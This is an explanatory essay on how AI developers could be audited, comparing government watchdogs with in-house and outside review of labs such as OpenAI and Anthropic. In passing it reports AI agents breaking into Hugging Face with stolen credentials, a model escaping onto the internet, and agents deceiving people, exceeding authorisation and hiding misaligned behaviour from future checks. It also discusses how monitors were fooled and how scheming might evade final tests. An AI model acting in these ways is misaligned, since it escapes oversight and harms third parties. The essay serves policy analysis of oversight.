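AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the agents' reports were often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings. One agent left out a large amount of data while making a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The investigators expect that they missed other errors.

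They did check some of the basic facts in other ways. For example, to see whether their collection of transcripts was nearly complete, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Their account of how many agents took part is therefore more reliable than their account of what those agents were thinking, which depended more on the AI summaries.

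METR also acknowledged that it relies on good relationships with companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in after future incidents. It says this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report, although it stands by its main conclusions. Few auditors admit this so openly, and the admission confirms that an evaluator can depend on a company even if the company doesn't pay it.

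### AI agents as auditors

The investigators acknowledge that three people couldn't have produced anything like this analysis in six days without AI. But GPT-5.6 Sol was an odd choice of analyst, because copies of it made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested the summary may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved it. METR found no clear example of its analysis agents lying, but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

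The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the AI itself, using about $400,000 of free credits. OpenAI raised the amount of text they could process per minute tenfold and turned off cybersecurity safeguards that had been blocking their work. A less cooperative company could slow an investigation by leaving the original limits in place.

Using another developer's model would remove some of this dependence, though few companies would send their transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could analyse the transcripts on the company's own computers. It might be less capable and share some of the same faults. Investigators could measure those faults by planting known incidents in the transcripts and counting how many the agents find.

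The investigators thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of their AI agents' mistakes, so AI makes up for a shortage of time much better than for a shortage of judgement. As agents take over more of the reading, auditors will need experts who can tell when a fluent summary is wrong, and those are the people developers most want to hire.

### In-house, mixed and outsourced teams

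A developer that wants an audit can employ the whole team, hire an outside organisation, or combine the two:

| | In-house | Mixed | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Knows the company's systems well, but may share its blind spots | Combines knowledge of the company with specialists from elsewhere | Can compare several companies, but needs time to learn each one |
| Secrecy | Fewest people outside the company learn its secrets | Outsiders can see only what their part of the audit requires | More people and organisations hold secrets, so the rules have to be stricter |
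| Independence | The company controls pay and promotion | Depends on who leads the team and chooses the outsiders | Strongest if the company can't choose, pay or dismiss the team |

Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team of insiders and outside specialists under an in-house head of audit, which is probably the most practical choice for routine audits. Insiders can find the right records quickly, and outsiders can question assumptions that everyone at the company shares. But if the head of audit picks the outside specialists and controls what they see, they may be no more independent than she is. The board's safety committee should choose at least some of them and meet with them without her.

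After a serious incident, an outside organisation should lead the investigation, because the in-house auditors may have missed the warning signs. The auditors could still help the investigators find the right logs and explain how the systems work. The investigators should decide which questions to ask and how long to stay, and should have the money to buy their own computing power.

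## Checking compliance or judging the risk itself

A skilled team that can choose its own questions may still choose easy ones. An auditor can find out in a day or two whether staff ran a required test. Working out whether that test could have revealed a dangerous model may take months, and other experts may dispute the answer. Inspectors general have faced the same choice since 1978, and they have mostly checked compliance.

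### Why inspectors general favour compliance

In *Monitoring Government* (1993), the political scientist Paul Light distinguished three approaches to accountability. Compliance monitoring catches and punishes people who break rules. The performance approach sets goals and rewards people who reach them. The capacity approach gives an agency the staff, technology and organisation it needs to do its job.

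At a veterans' hospital with long waiting lists, the first approach would catch clerks who falsify the list, the second would pay managers a bonus for shorter waits, and the third would hire more doctors. These approaches can conflict. If the hospital has too few doctors, the bonus gives managers a reason to want the list falsified.

Light interviewed past inspectors general and studied their offices' growth and reports. He found that the offices focused mainly on compliance. They had plenty of auditors and investigators, but few had a strong team for evaluating whether programmes worked. The offices reported impressive savings and convictions, yet he saw little sign that the government had become less vulnerable to fraud.

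His explanation is mostly political. A member of Congress can take credit for an indictment within months, and telling an agency to enforce an existing rule costs very little. Hiring more doctors costs money long before it produces any benefit, and officials can argue for years about whether a shortage of doctors was the problem. An inspector general who wants a bigger budget therefore has good reason to produce results that Congress can count.

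In 2018, 73 federal inspectors general made more than 7,000 recommendations, according to *Shining a Brighter Light on the Work of Our Federal Watchdogs*, by the campaign group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). But agencies often don't act on them, and the savings that inspectors general report are hard to compare, because one may count a single year of reduced costs where another counts five. POGO wants a standard measure of return on investment, which would make the figures more trustworthy but could also make inspectors general focus more on raising them.

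Counting also changes the organisation under review. In *The Audit Society* (1999), Michael Power argues that organisations increasingly put their performance into a form that auditors can check, and that audits often have harmful side effects because they impose their own values. According to the London School of Economics, where he is a professor of accounting, Power found that organisations adopted numerical performance measures partly to make themselves auditable. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), he asks why this persists despite widespread criticism. Part of his answer is that keeping an audit trail trains people to go on producing accounts that an auditor can follow.

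Something similar could easily happen at an AI developer. If auditors count how many safety tests a team runs before each release, the team can run 200 simple ones and have no time left for the difficult one that might have found a problem.

These criticisms of government oversight are still current. Niskanen Center's *Oversight is good news for state capacity* argues that too much emphasis on process discourages agencies from taking sensible risks. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Oversight Matters*, a task force report, urges inspectors general to also work on management and performance, and to talk to managers routinely to prevent failures.

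### A target for findings

Suppose a watchdog at an AI developer has 100 staff-weeks a year. It can look for small breaches, such as missing signatures on test reports, or it can examine whether the company's monitoring would catch an agent that was trying to escape. Each small breach takes two staff-weeks to find, and fixing it prevents $100,000 of harm on average. Each staff-week spent examining the monitoring, up to 60, adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cost $200 million.

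A week on monitoring is then worth $200,000 on average and a week on small breaches $50,000, so a sensible watchdog spends the full 60 weeks on monitoring. Now suppose the board sets a target for findings:

| Target | Weeks on small breaches | Weeks on monitoring | Chance of finding the flaw | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 (20 findings) | 60 | 6% | $14 million |
| 35 findings | 70 | 30 | 3% | $9.5 million |
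| 50 findings | 100 | 0 | 0% | $5 million |

The watchdog with 50 findings looks by far the most productive but prevents the least harm. Without a target, the watchdog has a 94% chance of ending the year with 20 minor findings and no results from 60 weeks of work, so its head would need a patient board.

The numbers are invented, and a real watchdog wouldn't know them. If the flaw would cost less than $50 million, the small breaches would be the better use of her time. Managers who dislike the monitoring review can always say she has exaggerated the danger. Small breaches can also be early signs of a large problem, as the agents' unauthorised message board was at OpenAI, so it would be a mistake to stop looking for them. The board could instead reserve some weeks for the large question and judge that work by its quality, whether or not it finds a flaw.

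### The High-Risk List and the Afghanistan reports

Some government watchdogs assess whether a whole programme is sound. Since 1990 GAO has kept a High-Risk List of areas that are especially vulnerable to waste or mismanagement or need major reform. It updates the list about every two years, at the start of a new Congress, and the February 2025 edition had 38 areas. In 2001, for example, it added the government's shortage of people with critical skills, which can do great damage even if no one breaks a rule.

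An area stays on the list until the agencies responsible show real progress and have leaders who support the work and enough people to do it. That can take a very long time, and Medicare has been on the list from the beginning. But by GAO's own estimate, progress on high-risk areas produced about $759 billion in financial benefits over 19 years, which suggests that slow work on large problems can also produce numbers that impress Congress.

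Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction in 2008. For years the office mostly did ordinary audits and investigations, which found problems such as buildings that nobody used. In 2014 it also set up a team to write lessons-learned reports about the whole effort. The team's 2016 report on corruption concluded that the United States had made the problem worse by spending more money than Afghanistan could absorb and by working with corrupt strongmen. A 2021 report found that officials had set unrealistic deadlines and prioritized spending quickly.

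The law made this work easier in both cases. It requires GAO to evaluate the results of government programmes and lets it start evaluations on its own initiative. GAO covers the whole government, so it can take on a problem that belongs to no single agency. The Afghanistan office covered reconstruction money whichever department spent it, and Congress told it to recommend policies as well as detect fraud.

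Ordinary inspectors general also have a duty to promote efficiency and effectiveness, so legal wording can't be the whole explanation. The Afghanistan office had a single subject and a separate team for drawing lessons, which didn't have to compete with investigators over each week's work. The office was also temporary, so its staff were probably less worried about staying on good terms with officials.

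Even so, the first lessons report didn't appear until 15 years into the war. The Washington Post, which sued to get the team's interview notes, reported in 2019 that the published reports left out some of the harshest criticism.

### Following a framework and having a good one

A compliance auditor at an AI developer checks whether the company followed its safety framework. A different auditor might ask whether the framework is adequate. Suppose a framework requires a test, before each release, of whether the model can help with biological weapons. The compliance auditor checks that staff ran the test and that the model scored below the limit. The other auditor asks whether a model that scored below the limit could still help someone make a weapon.

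The Illinois audits that begin in 2028 will mostly check compliance, while the licensed verifiers in the proposed FRONTIER Act would judge the risk itself. The difference matters a lot now because developers' frameworks are weak. Even the best of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed got only about a third of the possible marks, so a company could follow its own framework perfectly and still manage its risks badly.

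METR has tried to judge the risk itself. Between March and November 2026, it published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low. The most revealing review, from May, covers a section on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic hadn't shown it.

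The staff survey behind Anthropic's argument had a small sample, and the company had wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of its own later tests, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field.

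A compliance auditor would have found little wrong, because Anthropic had published a risk report as its policy required. METR's objections seem to have had some effect on the report. METR reviewed a planned revision alongside the original and expected Anthropic to update the public version accordingly. In March, METR (2026) also reviewed two versions of a report on whether Opus 4.6 might engage in sabotage.

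How much a reviewer can judge depends on what she sees. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. A reviewer who sees only the company's report can spot a gap in the reasoning but will probably miss an incident that the report leaves out.

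The November review drew on much more private data, and it shows that checking compliance can involve judging the risk itself. To assess whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, METR had to estimate how fast research was speeding up, and it concluded only that a crossing was plausible. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, read her colleagues' wider assessment of Anthropic's research speed and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

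Judgements like these are hard for outsiders to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on the wider assessment, but a sceptic complained that the redacted report "is missing too much". A compliance finding is easier to defend, because the auditor can usually point to the rule and the missing document.

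Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but it hadn't done so when thezvi discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If the Trust commissioned the next review, METR or another reviewer would answer to the trustees rather than to the managers who wrote the report.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's most ambitious attempt to judge the risk itself was its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The assessment didn't start from any company's framework. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them.

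METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, explains how it broke the problem into three parts:

- Capability: METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. Agents could finish some software projects that would take an expert weeks, but they were much worse at strategy and stealth.
- Motive: METR collected real incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.
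- Safeguards: A METR researcher at Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company prioritized shutting it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two months after the report came out. That attack wasn't quite what METR had described, but it makes the warning look well judged.

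Checking that each company had a monitoring system and kept it switched on would have missed most of this. METR also thinks that periodically assessing a whole company is more promising for this kind of risk than assessing one model at its release, since agents can misbehave inside the company long before the release.

METR can afford to spend months on a question that may have no clear answer. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and its donors don't pay it per finding. But it can't do this work without the companies' cooperation, and it has admitted that this dependence shaped parts of its report on the Hugging Face break-in. It needed four companies to cooperate for the Frontier Risk Report, so it probably felt some of the same pressure there.

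An evaluator's wish to stay on good terms with a company is a bigger problem for judgements about risk than for compliance checks. She can't easily pretend that a missing test took place, but she can choose "plausible" over "likely" without writing anything false. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out standard questions for developers to answer with METR's help. The questions cover incidents involving the developers' agents, whether agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up research. A company would find it harder to steer an evaluator away from a question she asks every developer.

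### Changing the framework

A developer can also pass a compliance check by rewriting the rules. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy promised a pause if the company's safeguards fell short of what a model required. An auditor who found weak safeguards and no pause would have reported a breach. After Anthropic removed the promise in the policy's third version, an auditor who found the same weak safeguards would have no broken promise to report, although the model would be just as dangerous.

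In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the new version of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and points out that Anthropic can change it at any time. It still calls for a safety roadmap, a risk report every three to six months, and a say for the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust over big advances in capability. Anthropic also lists what it would like all developers to be required to do, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard on its own.

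Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change again in the autumn, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises his defence as a need for flexibility. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier. As evidence that it still makes sacrifices, he said it had its first Mythos-class models in February but held them back from general release until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards.

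This argument has some merit, because nobody knew in 2023 which tests a 2026 model would need, and forcing a company to follow an outdated rule can waste effort that should go toward a new danger. But a company could use the same argument to drop any promise that had become expensive, and Anthropic judged for itself whether the argument was good enough.

Calvin also criticised Anthropic for writing a second, weaker document, its "frontier compliance framework", which he says has no binding provisions on internal deployment. thezvi reports that Amodei defended this, too, as necessary for flexibility. Under SB 53, California can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework, so every developer has a reason to promise less in the document the state enforces.

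The February change may have made it easier to audit the risk itself. A policy with few firm promises gives a compliance auditor little to check, but the regular risk reports explain Anthropic's reasoning at length, and METR has been able to find weak points in it.

An auditor also needs to review changes to the framework, or a company could pass by rewriting it. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The auditor could add her own opinion on whether the change increases the risk, and report for the next year on whether the company would have met the old version. Such an auditor would have recorded xAI's change from "would" to "may" as a weaker promise, even if xAI complied perfectly with the new wording.

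## Audit after the fact or a veto before release

An auditor who thinks a company's safety framework is too weak can tell the board or the public, but she usually can't stop the company from releasing a model. Most government watchdogs have the same limitation, because they examine decisions others have already made. Reviewing decisions afterward works fairly well for government spending, but an AI model can do serious harm before an auditor finishes her report.

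### Why inspectors general can't halt a programme

US law lets an agency head transfer related offices and duties to an inspector general, but 5 U.S.C. § 422 excludes "program operating responsibilities". The Congressional Research Service explains that an inspector general who ran or changed a programme couldn't audit it impartially afterwards.

Suppose veterans' hospitals needed their inspector general's approval before using new scheduling software. If the software then hid long waits, the inspector general would have to investigate a system the office had approved, and an honest report would embarrass the people writing it.

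An inspector general who finds a dangerous project can only recommend stopping it. In 1998 the Congressional Research Service listed, but did not endorse, the option of letting inspectors general halt projects with "particularly serious or flagrant problems". Only the Inspector General for Foreign Assistance had ever held such a power, and that office no longer existed.

If an inspector general froze a payment for a month and the freeze turned out to be a mistake, she would have a reason to defend it in her next audit. That is true even though halting a project isn't quite the same as running it, and she wouldn't have decided how to spend the money.

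### Approval in advance

Some national audit bodies approve decisions before they take effect. In Chile, many decrees and large contracts need clearance from the Comptroller General. A ministry that wants to build a hospital, for example, sends the contract to the comptroller, whose lawyers have 15 days to clear it or return it with objections. They can extend that deadline by another 15 days.

Chile's President can override most of the comptroller's objections, but only if every minister signs too, and the comptroller then sends a copy of the decree to the Chamber of Deputies. The President can't override an objection that a decree is unconstitutional, and that dispute goes to the Constitutional Court.

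The comptroller checks whether the contract is legal and may not judge whether the hospital is a good idea. This keeps the review short, but a legal contract for a badly designed hospital will pass. An AI regulator could probably check within 30 days whether a developer had run every test its framework required, but deciding whether the model was safe would often take much longer.

A veto of this kind can stop very large projects. In October 2025 Italy's Court of Auditors refused to clear the government's plan for a €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily, nearly three months after ministers approved it. Italian law, like Chile's, lets ministers override such a refusal.

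Audit bodies are wary of this work. Their international organisation, INTOSAI, acknowledged in its *Lima Declaration* (1977) that advance audits can prevent damage, but warned that they create too much work and blur responsibility. Chile has exempted many smaller and routine decisions to limit the workload. Blurred responsibility is harder to fix. If the hospital contract turns out to be corrupt, the minister can point to the comptroller's approval. The comptroller also does ordinary audits, so she may have to investigate a contract that her office cleared.

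Officials with a veto also tend to get more blame for a disaster than for a delay. If they clear a dangerous model, the public will hear about it, but if they hold back a safe one for six months, the people it would have helped may never know what they missed. This gives officials a reason to be slow even when there is good evidence that a model is safe.

### Roads in Java and mayors in Brazil

Audits after the fact avoid these problems, but they prevent harm only if expecting an audit makes people behave better. Two studies that used random selection suggest that it does.

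*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit. Olken randomly chose some villages and told them before construction began that government auditors would definitely come and would read out their findings at a village meeting.

To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used. Olken's team also checked local prices and wages, then compared the likely cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. About 28% of the money was missing in ordinary villages and about 19% in those that expected an audit.

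The certainty of an audit prevented roughly a third of the theft. One reason it didn't prevent more is that the auditors mostly found procedural faults, which rarely gave prosecutors enough for a case. Project officials who expected an audit also gave more jobs to their relatives, so some of the corruption may just have changed form.

In 2003, a Brazilian federal agency began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. The lottery picked some more than once, so Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan could compare previously audited municipalities with others having their first audit in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018).

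Being audited reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action, such as a prosecution, about 20% more likely. The researchers attribute most of the reduction to politicians' fear of penalties other than losing an election. Audits with no legal consequences would probably have achieved much less.

In both countries, people could survive the harm, and there was someone to punish for it. A village whose road wears out early can build another, and prosecutors can charge a corrupt mayor after he leaves office. Many failures at AI developers are similar. If a company exaggerates how closely it monitors its agents, an auditor can expose this a year later and a state can seek penalties.

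Other failures may be impossible to reverse or punish adequately afterward. Nobody can take back a model's weights once thieves have copied them. A company whose model helped kill thousands of people might go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, so the threat of paying wouldn't deter it enough. If AI agents escaped human control altogether, there might be no court left to punish anyone.

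### How many models an audit would miss

Even when audits after the fact can deter a company, they may finish too late to reveal much about its current models. The Defense Department's inspector general took more than eight months to review Pete Hegseth's use of Signal, a fairly narrow question about one official. An equally long review of OpenAI's safety testing that began on 9 July 2026, the date Apollo Research's *Scheming research* gives for the system card of GPT-5.6 Sol, would end after 9 March 2027.

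| Date | Day of the audit | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2026 | 0 | The audit begins |
| 16 July | 7 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| Early September | About 60 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | About 75 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 28 September | 81 | OpenAI says it won't release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 16 November | 130 | California sues OpenAI |
| 9 March 2027 | 243 | The auditor publishes her report |

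OpenAI released three newer models in the first third of the audit. At that pace, it would release about nine by the time the report appeared. That estimate is probably too high, because companies often release several related models together, but the report would still be out of date. An OpenAI spokesperson said in late September that more models would come soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

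A faster audit would help only a little. Even the kind of eight-week rapid review that Gomez and colleagues suggest would have ended around the time GPT-6 Astra came out. A slow audit is more useful if it examines things that change less often than the models, such as who responds to a monitoring alert and what they are allowed to switch off.

### Harm before the final version

A veto on release can also come too late. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed within days of each other in July, both involving internal models that the public never had. One was the Hugging Face break-in. In the other, a model that OpenAI had told to keep its benchmark results private hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

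Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. A veto on public release wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, just as a regulator's power to block the aircraft's sale wouldn't have protected those people.

Outside evaluators have usually tested finished models shortly before launch, as El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad para investigar la subversión* notes. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that such tests could miss scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers don't want while hiding its intentions or abilities from them.

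A final test catches a scheming model unless the model is careful about when it misbehaves and researchers also can't understand its reasoning. In that case, Apollo Research thinks an earlier version of the model might still reveal the problem.

For example, a model halfway through training might write that it will follow the rules only until its developers stop checking. If the developers respond by training it on examples of more acceptable reasoning and such remarks disappear, the model may have given up the plan, or it may have learned not to write it down. A test of the finished model might not show which, but someone who had seen the earlier version would know to investigate.

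Apollo Research wants outsiders to test intermediate versions of a model, inspect the training data and review a record of what the developers changed after each warning sign. The record matters because each change may be sensible by itself, but a long series can gradually train the model to look safe. Apollo thinks companies could share this record more easily than the training data, though nobody yet knows how much correction is too much.

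This argument warrants caution. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and it wrote in July that nobody had yet seen a scheming model emerge in the wild. It also intends to carry out these assessments, so it would benefit if they became standard. But the concern is less hypothetical than it was. El Observador reports that OpenAI found a model leaving instructions for future versions on how to hide errors and misaligned behaviour.

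Internal use creates a separate risk. As Transformer points out, a model that writes most of a company's code could sabotage experiments or hide inconvenient results, which could affect the next model before either is released. Apollo Research has therefore called for developers to make a safety case before deploying a model internally. If a company gave someone a veto, it would make sense to apply it to internal deployment as well as public release.

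### Who can stop a release now

In almost every case, the developer's managers decide whether to release a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that outside evaluators can find a problem and retest the model after the company tries to fix it, but the decision stays with the developer. The developer also keeps this decision under the White House Accord.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's Foundation can also halt a release, and its chair says it has formally asked for two delays.

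Governments have much less control before a release. No federal law requires a developer to get approval for a new model. The proposed FRONTIER Act would allow emergency suspensions. California sued OpenAI only after the break-in. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but it doesn't approve models in advance.

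### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. It sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this might have been unsafe.

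Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up at an obstacle. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Press reports attribute the decision to the company and don't mention the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's 2025 framework left final decisions to its leaders, so they probably made this one, perhaps on Jain's advice. They relied on OpenAI's own tests. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Journal didn't identify the two evaluations on which the model did worse. Without the scores and the required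 standard, outsiders can't tell whether the model narrowly failed or was far too dangerous to release.

The decision shows that managers will sometimes give up a release for safety reasons. OpenAI announced it at an awkward time, the day before a developer conference where it has often presented new models. But the loss was probably bearable, because GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old and OpenAI had released two other models the week before. The company was also under heavy pressure after a summer of incidents. It might decide differently if a rival had a much better model and OpenAI had nothing else to sell.

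The decision also applied only to public release. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but sets "an extremely high bar" for shipping them to users. It is unclear whether employees can still use GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that exceeds its authorisation could do a lot of damage inside OpenAI, where it may have access to code and research systems that customers never see.

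Outside researchers at Transluce plan to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to judge whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Including a model that OpenAI rejected would be useful, because records of that decision should show what standard the company applied and who applied it.

### Continuous audits, short holds and a separate veto

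A continuous audit follows a model through training and use, so the auditor doesn't have to start from nothing when a release is near. METR's assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is a limited version of this. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, suggests testing when the risk may have risen, such as when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks or when a company gives a released model new tools.

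Apollo Research thinks assessments during training needn't delay a release the way tests of the final version do, because they run alongside the developer's own work. The main weakness of a continuous audit is that the auditor may see a danger early but have no power to stop it. She may also get drawn into the work she is meant to judge. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug its training runs, so it would be a poor choice to judge afterwards whether staff had debugged them properly. Inspectors general avoid this conflict because they are banned from taking on operating duties.

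A company could give its auditor a limited power to delay releases, such as one hold of up to 14 days per new model. The auditor would send the reasons to the board's safety committee, and the release would go ahead when the hold expired unless the committee extended it. Under a similar rule in American merger law, companies planning a large merger must usually notify the government and wait 30 days. If officials still object after any extended review, they generally have to persuade a court to block the deal.

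A fourteen-day hold would be a modest delay, about an eighth of the 110 days that Gomez and colleagues give as the gap between major releases. But two weeks isn't long enough to investigate a subtle flaw, and a company could wait for the hold to expire. The auditor would also have some interest in proving that her hold was justified, so someone else should review it afterwards.

The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft and can ground them. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but has no power to approve aircraft. Congress separated the board from the Transportation Department in 1974 so that investigators could criticise the department freely. After the 737 MAX crashes, the board could question the assumptions behind the aircraft's certification without having to defend a decision of its own.

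OpenAI has the beginnings of a similar arrangement. The Safety and Security Committee has the veto, and Infobae reports that the committee will get the embedded evaluators' full reports and can talk to them directly. The evaluators could later examine whether the committee used its veto well, although their agreements with OpenAI don't clearly give them that job.

Two of the problems already discussed show how differently these arrangements could work:

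| | Agents reaching the internet in late May 2026 | A deceptive model due for release in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit lasting eight months | Report in late January 2027 | Report in June 2027 |
| Continuous audit | A warning within days, if the auditor could see the logs | A warning during training |
| 14-day hold on releases | No effect, because the tests were internal | Delay until later in October, or longer if the committee agreed |
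| Committee with a veto | A halt to the tests, if someone told the committee and its powers covered them | No release |

The committee would still have to base its decisions on uncertain evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model will behave outside the settings in which researchers tested it. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said the results are less reliable when researchers test several agents together than when they test a single model.

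A company therefore needs to decide in advance who has the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. If the auditor has to prove that a model is dangerous, a clever and deceptive model will usually get through, but requiring the developer to prove that it is safe will delay some harmless models for months. For a minor update to a chatbot, it may be good enough to make the auditor prove danger. For a model that can break into other companies' systems, it is much safer to make the developer prove safety, and this should happen before employees start using the model.
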